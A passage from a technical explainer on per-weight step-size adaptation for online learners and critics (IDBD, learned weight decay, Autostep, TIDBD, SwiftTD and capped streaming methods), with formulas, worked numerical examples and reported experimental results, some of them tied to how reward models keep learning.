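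Degris and colleagues compared IDBD with an "oracle" on the same task. They set the oracle's 15 constant weights to their correct values, fixed those weights' step sizes at 0, and searched for the best step size for the other five. IDBD had to learn which weights were constant, and it did as well as the oracle over 200,000 steps.

Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, ran the task again, with and without noise in the target. They averaged the squared error over all 200,000 steps and over ten runs, using the best settings they found for each method. The first row of the table was calculated and added for scale. It shows a learner that always predicts 0, which has a mean squared error of 5 without noise because each of the five relevant weights contributes 1.

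| Method | No noise | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Plain gradient descent (the delta rule) | 3.628 | 5.119 |
| Plain gradient descent with fixed weight decay | 2.726 | 4.087 |
| Learned weight decay alone | 1.653 | 3.044 |
| IDBD | 1.486 | 2.937 |
| IDBD with fixed weight decay | 1.301 | 2.718 |
| IDBD with learned weight decay | 1.246 | 2.646 |

Without noise, IDBD removes 70% of the error that comes from always predicting 0, while plain gradient descent with its best step size removes only 27%. With noise, no method can get its error below 1, because the noise is unpredictable.

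Gluck and colleagues described a similar experiment with people, using four two-valued cues. Only one cue predicted the right category, with 90% reliability. Its meaning reversed 11 times in 420 trials, more often towards the end. Someone who has learned which cue matters can recover quickly from each reversal, because only the cue's meaning has changed. Gluck and colleagues reported that IDBD could model people's performance, but the standard delta rule could not.

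The flipping task shows that IDBD can identify which weights should keep learning, but it does not test whether a weight that IDBD has nearly frozen can start learning again, because the 15 irrelevant weights stay irrelevant for the whole run. The human experiment does not test this either, because the same cue matters throughout. Whether such a weight can start learning again depends on how fast a very small step size can grow.

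### Why RMSProp and Adam do not do this job

RMSProp also gives every weight its own step size, and so does Adam, an optimiser with momentum (it moves each weight by a running average of its gradients). Both base a weight's step size on its average squared gradient. In the flipping task, the gradient for weight $i$ is $\delta x_i$. The error $\delta$ is the same for every weight, and all the inputs have the same variance, so the average of $(\delta x_i)^2$ is about the same for all 20 weights. RMSProp and Adam therefore give almost the same step size to the weights that flip and the weights that never move. Both optimisers did slightly worse than plain gradient descent in the tests by Degris and colleagues.

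IDBD depends on whether successive gradients have the same sign, and RMSProp loses that information when it squares them. Consider one weight with gradients +1, +1, +1, +1 and another with +1, −1, +1, −1. The average square is 1 in both cases, so RMSProp gives the two weights the same step size, while IDBD raises the step size of the first and lowers that of the second. Adding momentum doesn't fix this, because it spreads the effect of each gradient over several updates but leaves the total effect about the same, so noise keeps moving a weight that should stay put.

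Degris and colleagues also used a version with two weights, which makes the paths of the step sizes easy to plot. The first true weight is always 0, and the second has a one-half chance of switching sign every 20 steps. The best constant step sizes are 0 for the first and about 0.33 for the second. RMSProp moved both step sizes up or down together, and in two of three runs it ended further from the best pair than it had started. IDBD consistently moved closer to the best pair.

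In the random-walk task, by contrast, the best step size keeps changing. RMSProp moved its step size the wrong way, but IDBD followed the best value closely, both up and down. This is direct evidence that IDBD can raise a step size when errors become systematic, but the conditions were mild. The drift rate changed only rarely, and Degris and colleagues reported the best settings for each method. The best step size is above 0.09 for about 97% of the possible drift rates, so the task rarely required a step size to recover from a very low value.

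RMSProp and Adam are still useful because they divide each weight's gradients by their typical size, which brings the updates to a similar scale even if one weight's gradients are a thousand times larger than another's. IDBD doesn't correct for such differences, and Degris and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches.

### Learned weight decay

A step size controls how much a weight takes in from new data, but it does not remove anything that the weight already holds. Weight decay does, by shrinking the weight towards 0 by a fraction $\lambda$ at each update. Engineers normally use one fixed fraction for all weights. Ramesh and colleagues gave each weight its own and learned it in the same way as IDBD learns step sizes. They call the method Forgetting through Adaptive Decay, or FADE:

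$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \gamma_i + \theta_\lambda\,\delta\,x_i\,g_i, \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow e^{\gamma_i},$$

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i\,(1-\lambda_i-\alpha x_i^2)^+ - \lambda_i w_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow (1-\lambda_i)\,w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i .$$

Here $g_i$ serves as the trace. It estimates how the weight would differ if its decay had always been slightly stronger. More decay lowers a positive weight, so its $g_i$ is normally negative. If the current error also pushes the weight down, the product is positive and the decay gets stronger, but if the error pushes the weight up, the decay weakens.

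On the flipping task without noise, the decay fractions of the irrelevant weights rose to about 0.9, so each step removed about 90% of their value. The decay fractions of the relevant weights settled near 0.02, giving those weights a memory of about 50 steps. FADE alone did slightly worse than IDBD, which did not surprise Ramesh and colleagues because the task was designed to favour step-size adaptation. Combining the two worked best, perhaps partly because a true weight that flips between +1 and −1 averages 0, so moving an old estimate towards 0 reduces the error after the next flip.

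With weight decay in the version above, a weight keeps shrinking by $\lambda_i$ even when its step size is zero and it has stopped learning from errors. Ramesh and colleagues also tried multiplying the decay by the step size, so that both stop together. This did slightly worse, with a mean squared error of 1.270 instead of 1.246 without noise. But only this second version preserves what a frozen weight has learned, which matters more than the small difference in error for a reward model that its designers want to keep unchanged.

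FADE also works on deep networks, within limits. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten characters in 47 classes, shuffling the class labels every 2,500 images. Applied only to the last layer, FADE averaged 80.7% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the best earlier method. Most of this gain came from using decay in the last layer only, since a well-chosen fixed decay there reached 80.1%. Learning the decay helped most when the starting value was poor, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 75.0% in the worst case. Accuracy fell to 53.5% when they applied the same updates to every layer, which suggests that a derivation for linear learners is inadequate for hidden layers.

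### Tracking in a world that does not change

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argued that many learners should keep learning even in a fixed world. If a learner cannot represent the whole world at once, the best weights depend on which part of it the learner is currently in.

Suppose a robot spends 100 steps in the dark half of a building, then 100 in the bright half, and so on. It uses a single weight to predict brightness, which is 0 in the dark half and 1 in the bright half. The building never changes. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 at every step. A weight with a constant step size of 0.5 makes errors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on after each crossing. Their squares total about 1.33 over the 100 steps, so the average squared error is 0.013.

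Sutton and colleagues also showed, using a small artificial problem and the board game Go, that a learner that kept adjusting to its current situation could do better than one that converged. When they used IDBD to learn the step sizes in the artificial problem, it had a large long-term effect on performance. It made only a small difference on a comparable problem where convergence was the right strategy.

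So a run of errors in the same direction does not always mean that a critic or reward model's earlier training was wrong. If a reward model is too simple to score both poems and computer programs well, its weights could move back and forth as the agent switches between them. Keeping the step sizes high may help it score each kind better while the agent works on it, but the agent's objective will then depend on what the agent has been working on recently.

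### The sensitivity to the meta-step size

IDBD sets a step size for every weight, but it still needs a hand-chosen meta-step size $\theta$, and the best value depends heavily on the scale of the data. Degris and colleagues repeated the flipping task with true weights of ±0.1 and ±10 instead of ±1. The best meta-step size changed by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain gradient descent did not change.

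This happens because of the product $\delta x_i h_i$ in the updates. If all the targets become ten times larger, so do the errors and the traces, and the product becomes a hundred times larger. The meta-step size then has to be a hundred times smaller to produce the same step sizes. Going from ±0.1 to ±10 multiplies the targets by 100, so the meta-step size should shrink by four orders of magnitude. The fifth order of magnitude in the observed shift could come from testing only widely spaced values of $\theta$. A reward model would have the same problem if its human raters moved from a 10-point scale to a 100-point one.

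Mahmood had found the same weakness in 2010, using simulated data and sensor readings from a robot. For IDBD and several related methods, the best meta-step size differed by orders of magnitude between problems, and most of them worked well on any one problem only within a narrow range of values. He also warned that a high initial step size can make the weights diverge before the adaptation has time to reduce it.

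A badly chosen meta-step size can leave a weight stuck at the wrong value. If the single weight from before has a target of 10 instead of 1, with the same settings, its step size goes 0.10, 0.25, 1.84. The third step carries the weight from 3.2 to 15.7, well past the target. The error is now −5.7, but the trace is +12.5, so the fourth observation cuts the step size to 0.0014 and the fifth cuts it to about one millionth. From then on, every error is about −5.7. Because the errors are consistently negative, the step size should rise. But the trace fades at a rate set by the step size, which is now almost zero, so the trace stays positive, each new error lowers the step size further, and the weight remains at 15.7.

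With a meta-step size of 0.001, the step sizes would have matched the table above exactly, and the weight would have approached 10 smoothly. Autostep, which Mahmood introduced in the same thesis, rescales IDBD's updates so that a single meta-step size can work across such different problems.

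## How does Autostep avoid tuning and overshooting?

*Tuning-free step-size adaptation* (Mahmood, Sutton and colleagues, 2012) introduced Autostep, which changes IDBD in two ways. It divides each weight's meta-update by a running record of how large that weight's meta-updates have been. It also shrinks all the step sizes whenever the next update would overshoot the target.

### The running record

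IDBD's best meta-step size $\theta$ depends on the scale of the data because the product $\delta x_i h_i$ varies with that scale. A fixed $\theta$ can therefore suit every task only if the algorithm removes the effect of scale.

Mahmood first tried dividing by a running average of $|\delta x_i h_i|$, but an average reacts too slowly to rare, extreme values. If the products have averaged 1 and the next one is 500, the average hardly moves. With $\theta = 0.01$, the logarithm of the step size then rises by nearly 5, which multiplies the step size by almost 150. Autostep therefore raises the record at once to any product that exceeds it:

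$$v_i \leftarrow \max\!\big(|\delta x_i h_i|,\; v_i + \lambda\,\alpha_i x_i^2\,(|\delta x_i h_i| - v_i)\big).$$

The ratio $\delta x_i h_i / v_i$ now lies between −1 and 1, so a meta-update with $\theta = 0.01$ can change a step size by at most about 1%. This also limits how fast a nearly frozen weight can start learning again.

In the earlier example, IDBD overshot a target of 10 and got stuck. With the same settings, Autostep's step size rises from 0.100 to 0.111, 0.122 and then 0.135, and the weight approaches 10 smoothly. The step sizes would be the same for a target of 1 or 1,000.

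The record rises at once but falls slowly, because $\lambda$ is small and the factor $\alpha_i x_i^2$ slows the fading further. Mahmood included that factor to make the averaging independent of the data's units and to stop the record from fading while an input is 0. The slow fading delays adaptation when the data shrink. If a reward model's human raters switch from a 100-point scale to a 10-point one, the products become 100 times smaller, so the step sizes adapt 100 times more slowly until the record comes down. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, an input of 1 and a step size that stays near 0.1, the record takes about 460,000 ratings to come down.

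### The overshoot bound

The second change depends on how much of the current error one update removes. With the delta rule, the new prediction for the same inputs is

$$\sum_i (w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i)\,x_i \;=\; \sum_i w_i x_i \;+\; \delta \sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 .$$

Subtracting this from the target gives the new error:

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta\,(1 - s), \qquad s = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 .$$

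The sum $s$ is the effective step size. At exactly 1 the error disappears, and above 1 it changes sign because the prediction has overshot. Mahmood reached the same condition, $s \le 1$, by requiring that the gradients before and after the update not point in opposite directions. (For a critic whose target includes its own later prediction, the new error has an extra term.)

When $s$ exceeds 1, Autostep divides every step size by $s$ before updating the weights. Suppose both weights start at 0, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the target is 10.

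| | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Step sizes | 0.6 and 0.225 | 0.4 and 0.15 |
| Effective step size | 0.6 × 1 + 0.225 × 4 = 1.5 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1 |
| New weights | 6 and 4.5 | 4 and 3 |
| New prediction | 6 + 9 = 15 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| New error | −5 | 0 |

Neither weight would overshoot alone, since their contributions to the effective step size are 0.6 and 0.9. Together they overshoot because both correct the same error. IDBD doesn't prevent this because it treats each weight separately.

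*Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) says the rescaling prevents updates that introduce more error, but an overshooting update increases the error only if $s$ is above 2. At $s = 1.5$, the error of 10 above still shrinks to −5. At $s = 3$, it would become −20, then 40, then −80 if the same example kept returning. Mahmood cites a standard stability condition for the delta rule with one shared step size, which amounts to keeping the average effective step size at or below 2. Autostep limits it to 1 on every example.

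Rescaling makes the initial step size much less important. The robot tasks described below have 57 inputs, most of them with variance 1, so an initial step size of 0.1 gives an effective step size of about 5.7. On a typical first example, rescaling cuts each step size to about 0.018. IDBD diverged on these tasks unless its step sizes started near 0.000002, while Autostep did not diverge even when Mahmood started them at 100.

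However, the cuts persist because the next meta-update starts from the rescaled values. They also apply to every weight, including those whose current input is 0, which did not contribute to the overshoot. If the effective step size is normally 0.5 and one faulty example has inputs ten times too large, it jumps to 50 and Autostep divides all the step sizes by 50. If the step sizes then grow by 1% per example, they need at least 390 more examples to recover.

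### The full algorithm

For each new example, Autostep computes the error $\delta$ and updates every weight's record $v_i$ with the formula above. It then changes the step sizes, skipping any weight whose record is still 0:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i \exp\!\left(\theta\,\frac{\delta x_i h_i}{v_i}\right).$$

Next it applies the overshoot bound to all the step sizes together:

$$m = \max\!\Big(1,\ \sum_j \alpha_j x_j^2\Big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i}{m}.$$

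Finally it updates the weights and the traces, as IDBD does:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i, \qquad h_i \leftarrow \big(1-\alpha_i x_i^2\big)\,h_i + \delta\,\alpha_i\,x_i .$$

The last formula no longer needs IDBD's $(\cdot)^+$, because the bound already keeps $\alpha_i x_i^2$ at or below 1.

The traces and records start at 0. Mahmood's settings are $\theta = 0.01$ and an initial step size of 0.1 or higher. For $\lambda$, the thesis gives $10^{-4}$ in the algorithm listing but recommends $10^{-2}$ as a starting point for new problems. Autostep stores four numbers per weight, and its computing time is proportional to the number of weights.

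### Tests on idealised tasks and robot sensors

Mahmood's first idealised task has 20 random inputs and target noise with variance 1. Fifteen of the true weights are always 0, and the other five follow a random walk with a drift variance of 1 per step. The second task raises the drift variance to 100, and the third raises the input variance to 100. Mahmood averaged the error over the last 10,000 of the 30,000 examples in each run, and over 30 runs.

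The other tasks used data from the Critterbot, a mobile robot with three motor-driven wheels, which moved at random in a closed area for about 40 hours. Each learner used 56 sensor readings and a constant input to predict one sensor's value 10 milliseconds later. The six target sensors measured light, motor speed, motor current, acceleration, rotation and distance to obstacles. Mahmood split the first three million readings into 30 stretches of 100,000 and measured the error over the second half of each.

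The comparison methods included the plain delta rule, IDBD and two other algorithms that learn a step size for every weight, K1 and ALAP. K1, which Sutton proposed in 1992, also divides its step sizes by a sum that grows with the inputs. ALAP, a 1998 method by Almeida and colleagues, divides its meta-updates by a running average of squared gradients.

On the first idealised task, the delta rule's best root-mean-square error was slightly above 10, and all three adaptive methods at least halved it. IDBD and K1 also beat the delta rule on the robot tasks, and IDBD's best error for the distance sensor was about a quarter of the delta rule's. ALAP did worse than the delta rule on all six robot tasks, so dividing the meta-updates by a running average does not by itself make a method reliable.

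Adding Autostep's changes one at a time brought the best meta-step sizes for different tasks closer together:

| Method | Best $\theta$, idealised tasks | Best $\theta$, robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| IDBD | About $10^{-4}$ on the first, $10^{-6}$ on the others | From below $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| With a running average | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| With the maximum as well | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | About $10^{-3}$ |
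| With rescaling as well (Autostep) | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | About $10^{-2}$ |

Without rescaling, no single value of $\theta$ suited both kinds of task. At $\theta = 10^{-2}$ the learner became unstable on the robot data, while at $10^{-3}$ its squared error on the idealised tasks was more than five times the lowest it could reach. With rescaling, $10^{-2}$ gave close to the best results on both.

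Mahmood had developed Autostep on these nine tasks, so its good results could partly reflect choices made to suit them. He therefore tested it on six new robot tasks, this time without bringing the inputs to a common scale. The same settings again gave nearly the best results Autostep could reach with any meta-step size. This is the best evidence for the method, although the data came from the same robot.

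According to the abstract of *Tuning-Free Step-Size Adaptation*, Autostep performs "as well or better" than existing methods. In the thesis, Autostep matched or beat a well-tuned IDBD on the robot tasks, but on the idealised tasks it was less accurate than IDBD and more accurate than the delta rule. Autostep's bound on the effective step size probably explains the lower accuracy. On the first idealised task, the best constant step size for the five drifting weights is about 0.14, if the step sizes for the other 15 are zero. With these values, the inputs still vary so much that the effective step size exceeds 1 on about a fifth of the examples. Each time, Autostep cuts all the step sizes, and they can grow back by only 1% per example.

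### How far "tuning-free" holds

Autostep still has three constants, and "tuning-free" means that one setting of them worked on every task tried. Changing $\lambda$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$ made little difference in these tests, but none of the tests included a lasting drop in the scale of the data, where $\lambda$ would matter most. Mahmood advised lowering $\theta$, and then $\lambda$, if Autostep diverged on a new problem.

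All of these tests used linear predictors, and Mahmood noted that nobody had proved that any algorithm in this family was stable. The runs were also short for a component meant to learn continually. Stochastic meta-descent, an extension of IDBD to nonlinear systems, performed almost identically to IDBD in Mahmood's tests. But in *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction*, it diverged on a random-walk task after about 8.2 million steps, too late for a run of 100,000 steps to reveal.

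Hypergradient descent, a related method that adjusts step sizes according to their effect on the next step's loss, also needs a safeguard. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) shows that the basic method eventually converges, but that the loss usually explodes first. One remedy, a "null step", prevents the loss from rising but requires an extra loss evaluation at every iteration. Autostep's bound needs only a sum over the current inputs, but it guarantees less because it covers only the current example.

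An update that fits one example exactly can worsen the prediction for another. In the two-input example, the rescaled update moved the weights from 0 and 0 to 4 and 3. If another example has inputs 1 and 0 and a target of 1, its error changes from 1 to −3. An effective step size of 1 also fits any noise in the latest target, because it makes the prediction equal to that target.

The bound restricts the share of the error that an update removes, however large the error is, so it also does not limit how far the weights can move. With an input of 1 and a step size fixed at 0.1, a weight that starts at 0 with a target of 1,000 moves by 100 at the first update and passes 900 after 22, without triggering the bound. A long run of false ratings could move a reward model just as far without any overshoot, so limiting its total movement requires a separate safeguard.

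## What changes when the component is a critic?

So far, each target has come from outside the learner, such as a sensor reading or a person's score. A critic usually learns from its own next prediction instead, because nobody can observe the total future reward until much later. Its errors can then all have the same sign even though nothing in the world has changed.

### The temporal-difference error

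Let $V(s)$ be the critic's prediction in state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $R$, the temporal-difference (TD) error is

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the critic predicts 5, the reward is 1, the next prediction is 6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is $1 + 5.4 - 5 = 1.4$. The weights then change as in the delta rule. A learner that uses its own predictions as targets is bootstrapping. *TIDBD* (Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues, 2018) points out that bootstrapping makes every TD problem somewhat non-stationary, so step sizes need to be able to rise as well as fall.

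Suppose an agent always walks from room A to room B and then out of the building, receiving a reward of 1 when it leaves. There is no discounting, each room has its own weight, both weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. After each walk, the prediction for B rises, to 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on. The target for A is the current prediction for B, so A's errors on the first five walks are 0, 0.1, 0.18, 0.243 and 0.292. They keep growing until about the tenth walk and never turn negative. A larger step size for A would help, because the right prediction for A is also 1.

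Now suppose A's prediction is right, at 1, but B's is too high, at 3. A's errors are positive for the first nine walks, and its prediction climbs to about 1.77 before falling back to 1. Freezing A while B's errors brought B down would have been better. The signs of A's early errors look just as systematic here as in the first case.

A change of policy also produces systematic errors. If one action earns 10 and the other earns 0, a policy that picks the better action half the time has a value of 5. Once the policy picks it 90% of the time, the value is 9, and the critic's errors average +4 until it catches up. The critic is out of date even though the environment hasn't changed.

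### TIDBD

TD learning often spreads one error over several recent predictions, because a reward may depend on something the agent did many steps earlier. An eligibility trace $z_i$ is a fading record of how active input $i$ has been, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly it fades. At $\lambda = 0$, the critic's target is the next reward plus the next prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, the target is all the reward that follows, without bootstrapping. Values in between give a weighted mix called the $\lambda$-return.

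TIDBD extends incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD) to this setting:

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow e^{\beta_i}, \qquad z_i \leftarrow \gamma\lambda z_i + x_i,$$

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,z_i, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i\,(1-\alpha_i x_i z_i)^+ + \alpha_i\,\delta\,z_i .$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the critic predicts only the next reward, $z_i$ equals $x_i$, and the algorithm is IDBD. Some earlier methods for TD learning, such as AlphaBound (2012), used a single step size for all weights, and that step size could only decrease.

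Kearney and colleagues tested whether TIDBD could find the relevant inputs on a task in which a car drives up a steep hill. The critic received the car's position and velocity along with ten random numbers. The step sizes for the relevant inputs grew, while those for the random ones stayed near zero. They also tested it on predicting the position of a robot arm's gripper, using 24 recordings of people operating the arm. TIDBD beat ordinary TD, AlphaBound and RMSProp at every $\lambda$ tried, as long as a repeated input reset its trace instead of adding to it. When repeated inputs added to the trace, TIDBD could become unstable at high $\lambda$, because the trace and the growing step size both amplified the same run of updates.

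### Which error should the step sizes minimise?

An update to a critic's weights can change both the prediction and the target. TIDBD's formula above ignores the effect on the target, which makes it a "semi-gradient" method. The alternative is to differentiate the whole TD error, which replaces $x_i$ in the first update with $x_i - \gamma x_i'$, where $x_i'$ is the input in the next state.

The difference between the semi-gradient and full-gradient rules can decide whether a step size rises or falls. Suppose a critic has a single weight $w$, with an input of 1 in one state and 2 in the next, no reward and a discount of 0.9. The two predictions are $w$ and $2w$, so the error is $1.8w - w = 0.8w$. The right value of $w$ is 0, but if it starts at 1 the error is +0.8, which pushes $w$ up and makes the next error larger. A critic that trains only on this transition diverges. Its errors all have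 the same sign, so the semi-gradient rule raises the step size and speeds up the divergence. The full-gradient rule lowers the step size because $x - \gamma x' = -0.8$ is negative. If the second state ends the episode and the critic also trains on that step, the added updates push $w$ down five times as strongly as the first ones push it up. Divergence is therefore a risk mainly for critics that learn from a skewed selection of transitions.

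*Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* compares the semi-gradient and full-gradient versions on a grid of 25 states, with one step size for all weights. Starting from a step size of 0.01, both versions raised it and learned faster than ordinary TD. Starting from 0.5, ordinary TD could not learn, while both versions lowered the step size and recovered. The semi-gradient version worked with a wider range of meta-step sizes than the full-gradient version, but its final error was higher than that of ordinary TD with the best starting step size, 0.05. The full-gradient version matched that error.

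*SwiftTD* (Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2024) found that the semi-gradient version did better on average on video games. In some games its error was less than half that of the full-gradient version, and in its worst game the full-gradient version was only 20% better. The critics in that comparison learned from the ordinary sequence of play, so the result gives little evidence about the divergent case above.

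The choice of $\lambda$ also matters, because TIDBD updates its weights toward the $\lambda$-return but adapts its step sizes to minimise the one-step error. *Step-size Adaptation for TD(λ)* (Javed, 2021) gives a small example in which this mismatch keeps a nearly frozen weight from ever reopening. The agent goes from A to B to C and receives a reward of 1 on the last step. The critic has one weight, $w$, whose input is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the correct weight is 1. But the one-step error at A is the difference between $w$ and B's prediction, which is always 0, so that error is smallest when $w = 0$.

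Javed started the step size at $10^{-10}$ and ran both TIDBD and a variant for five million steps. TIDBD never raised the step size, so the weight could move only about 0.00025 over the whole run. The variant, which Javed adapted from a 2015 thesis by Markus Thill, raised the step size until the weight reached 1 and then slowly lowered it. The variant differs from TIDBD only in that it multiplies the error by the trace $z_i$ instead of $x_i$ when it updates $\beta_i$. The agent is in B when the reward arrives, so $x_i$ is 0 and TIDBD cannot adjust the step size in response, but $z_i$ is still nonzero from the visit to A.

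This is direct evidence that an error-driven rule can reopen learning in a weight whose step size starts at one ten-billionth. The conditions were easy, with one weight, no noise and a meta-step size of 1.

### SwiftTD

Javed and colleagues later reported a mistake in Thill's derivation and derived a new rule for the $\lambda$-return. SwiftTD combines this rule with a bound on the effective step size and a way to shrink step sizes that are too large. It builds on True Online TD($\lambda$), a 2014 algorithm. Ordinary TD($\lambda$) only approximates learning from $\lambda$-returns, and the approximation gets worse as the step size grows. True Online TD($\lambda$) avoids this error, so it suits large steps better.

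SwiftTD updates the logarithm of each step size by

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \frac{\theta}{e^{\beta_i}+10^{-8}}\;\delta\,p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is a fading sum of the products $x_i h_i$. It records how much recent predictions would have changed if the step size had been larger, so a reward that arrives late can still affect the step sizes behind those predictions.

SwiftTD's division by the step size makes it easier to reopen learning in a nearly frozen weight. In IDBD and TIDBD, $h_i$ is a sum of past steps, so it shrinks along with the step size, and a nearly frozen weight adapts very slowly. The division cancels this effect, so the same short run of errors raises a step size of 0.00001 by roughly the same percentage as one of 0.01. The constant $10^{-8}$ weakens the cancellation when the step size is very small, and at $10^{-10}$ the growth is only about 1% of the full rate. The change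 in step size still depends on the square of the errors, because SwiftTD has no running record like Autostep's to remove their scale.

SwiftTD's bound also works differently from Autostep's. If the effective step size exceeds a limit, 0.5 by default, SwiftTD scales down only the current update. It then shrinks the stored step sizes separately, multiplying each by $0.9^{|x_i|}$, and resets the meta-gradient memory of the active inputs. This reduces a weight's step size by 10% if its input is 1 and leaves it unchanged if its input is 0.

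A faulty example does less lasting damage this way. In the earlier case, where the inputs were ten times too large, Autostep multiplied every step size by 0.02. If the inputs are normally 1, SwiftTD would multiply the active step sizes by $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

#### Results on Atari games

Javed and colleagues tested SwiftTD on the Atari Prediction Benchmark, in which trained policies play Atari games and the critic predicts the discounted future reward. Each run lasted 216,000 steps, or two hours of play. The critic was linear, with 112,916 inputs. To produce most of them, the researchers shrank each frame to 84 by 84 pixels and sorted each pixel's brightness into one of 16 bins, with one input for each combination of pixel and bin. The other 20 inputs held the previous action and reward.

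SwiftTD's error was no higher than True Online TD($\lambda$)'s in any game, and in some it was about ten times lower. On Atlantis and Pooyan, True Online TD($\lambda$) failed at every setting tried, while SwiftTD learned to predict when rewards were coming. In Pong, the pixels that received the most credit lay along the ball's paths.

These results required step sizes to grow. At least 7,056 pixel inputs are active at once, so SwiftTD's lower starting value of 0.00001 gives an effective step size of about 0.07, spread over the whole screen. To learn quickly from the few pixels that predict reward, SwiftTD had to raise their step sizes far above the rest. But those step sizes were small from the start, and none of the weights had been useful, been frozen and then become wrong.

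Javed and colleagues chose the best settings for each game separately. They say they tried the same number of settings for both methods, but the values they list give 120 combinations for SwiftTD and 60 for True Online TD($\lambda$). A wider search could explain a small advantage but is unlikely to explain a tenfold one. They also report that the overall pattern was the same when all games shared one set of settings.

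They then removed each part of the algorithm in turn:

| Part removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Step-size optimisation | Higher error in all games but one |
| Bound on the effective step size | Higher error in most games; divergence at every setting in Frostbite and Hero |
| Step-size decay | Usually little difference, but never an improvement |

The decay probably mattered little because the starting step sizes were so small that learning seldom hit the bound. Javed and colleagues expected the decay to matter more if the step sizes started too high.

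SwiftTD also reduced the error in almost all games when it trained the last layer of a small neural network. Its derivation covers only linear learners, so ordinary TD($\lambda$) trained the layer below. A designer could likewise apply SwiftTD to a deep critic's last layer, letting it resume learning while the other layers stay fixed, but this would not correct mistakes in those layers.

### Raising step sizes and capping them

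*Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) introduced AdaGain, which can in principle reopen learning in a critic, though not every adaptive method can. AdaGain chooses step sizes that keep future updates small, measuring each update before it is multiplied by the step size. Setting the step size to zero would not keep these updates small, because an incorrect critic would keep making large errors. For one weight with an input of 1, the update equals the error, so AdaGain minimises the same quantity as IDBD. AdaGain needs only a differentiable update rule, so it also covers TD learning, where the update is not the gradient of a fixed loss.

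AdaGain's test ran for three billion steps on a random walk whose drift and noise both changed periodically. AdaGain matched the best step size as it changed, while AdaGrad, whose step sizes only shrink, failed. This test is harder than the random walk of Degris and colleagues, who kept the noise constant. But as in IDBD, the logarithm of a step size grows at a rate proportional to the step size itself, so a nearly frozen weight would resume learning slowly.

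More recent work has concentrated on streaming reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from each experience once and then discards it. Deep networks are often unstable in this setting, because a single noisy error can cause a large update. Overshooting-bounded Gradient Descent (ObGD), from 2024, therefore limits the step size:

$$\alpha_t = \min\!\left(\alpha,\; \frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta_t|,1)\,\lVert z_t\rVert_1}\right).$$

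Here $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are constants and $\lVert z_t\rVert_1$ is the sum of the traces' absolute values. The step size never exceeds $\alpha$, even when the errors consistently point one way. The formula also limits the total movement of all the weights in one update to $1/\kappa$, however large the error is, which Autostep's bound does not do.

This protection can bias the critic. Suppose each episode ends after one step, with a reward of 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so the mean is 0. The critic has one weight, with an input of 1. If the cap limits the weight's move to 0.1 when the error is larger than 1, the rare high rewards lose most of their influence, and the weight settles near −0.67 instead of 0. Rescaling the rewards so that errors stay below 1 would prevent this.

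In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested whether such capped learners can recover from sudden changes. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, let it keep learning for 500,000 steps under the same conditions, and then jammed one leg, moved the goals or changed the floor's friction. The robot then had 1.5 million steps to adapt. The policy and the critic had separate optimisers. The table gives the highest success rate in each run, averaged over five runs.

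| Learner | Jammed leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adam, one experience at a time | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| PPO, a standard batch method | 49% | 9% | 4% |
| ObGD | 94% | 81% | 42% |
| AdaptiveObGD | 97% | 66% | 37% |
| AdaptiveObGD with layer normalisation | 86% | 85% | 68% |

AdaptiveObGD also divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradients, and layer normalisation keeps the activity within each layer on a steady scale. The PPO row shows the better version of PPO, which skipped the 500,000 steps before the change.

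A critic and policy can therefore recover from a change without any rule that raises step sizes, as long as their step sizes never become too small for learning to continue. Peak rates overstate the methods' typical performance, because each is the best of about 150 evaluations. On the slippery floor, ObGD peaked at 42% but averaged 11%. In a separate task, where a robot arm had to push a cube to a goal that had moved, the best method peaked at 78% and then fell to about 20%, so continued learning also eroded what the robot had just learned.

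Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, take another approach, in which the designer fixes the effect of each update instead of its step size. To remove a fraction $\eta$ of the TD error, the basic critic uses

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\eta}{\lVert \nabla V(s_t)\rVert^2},$$

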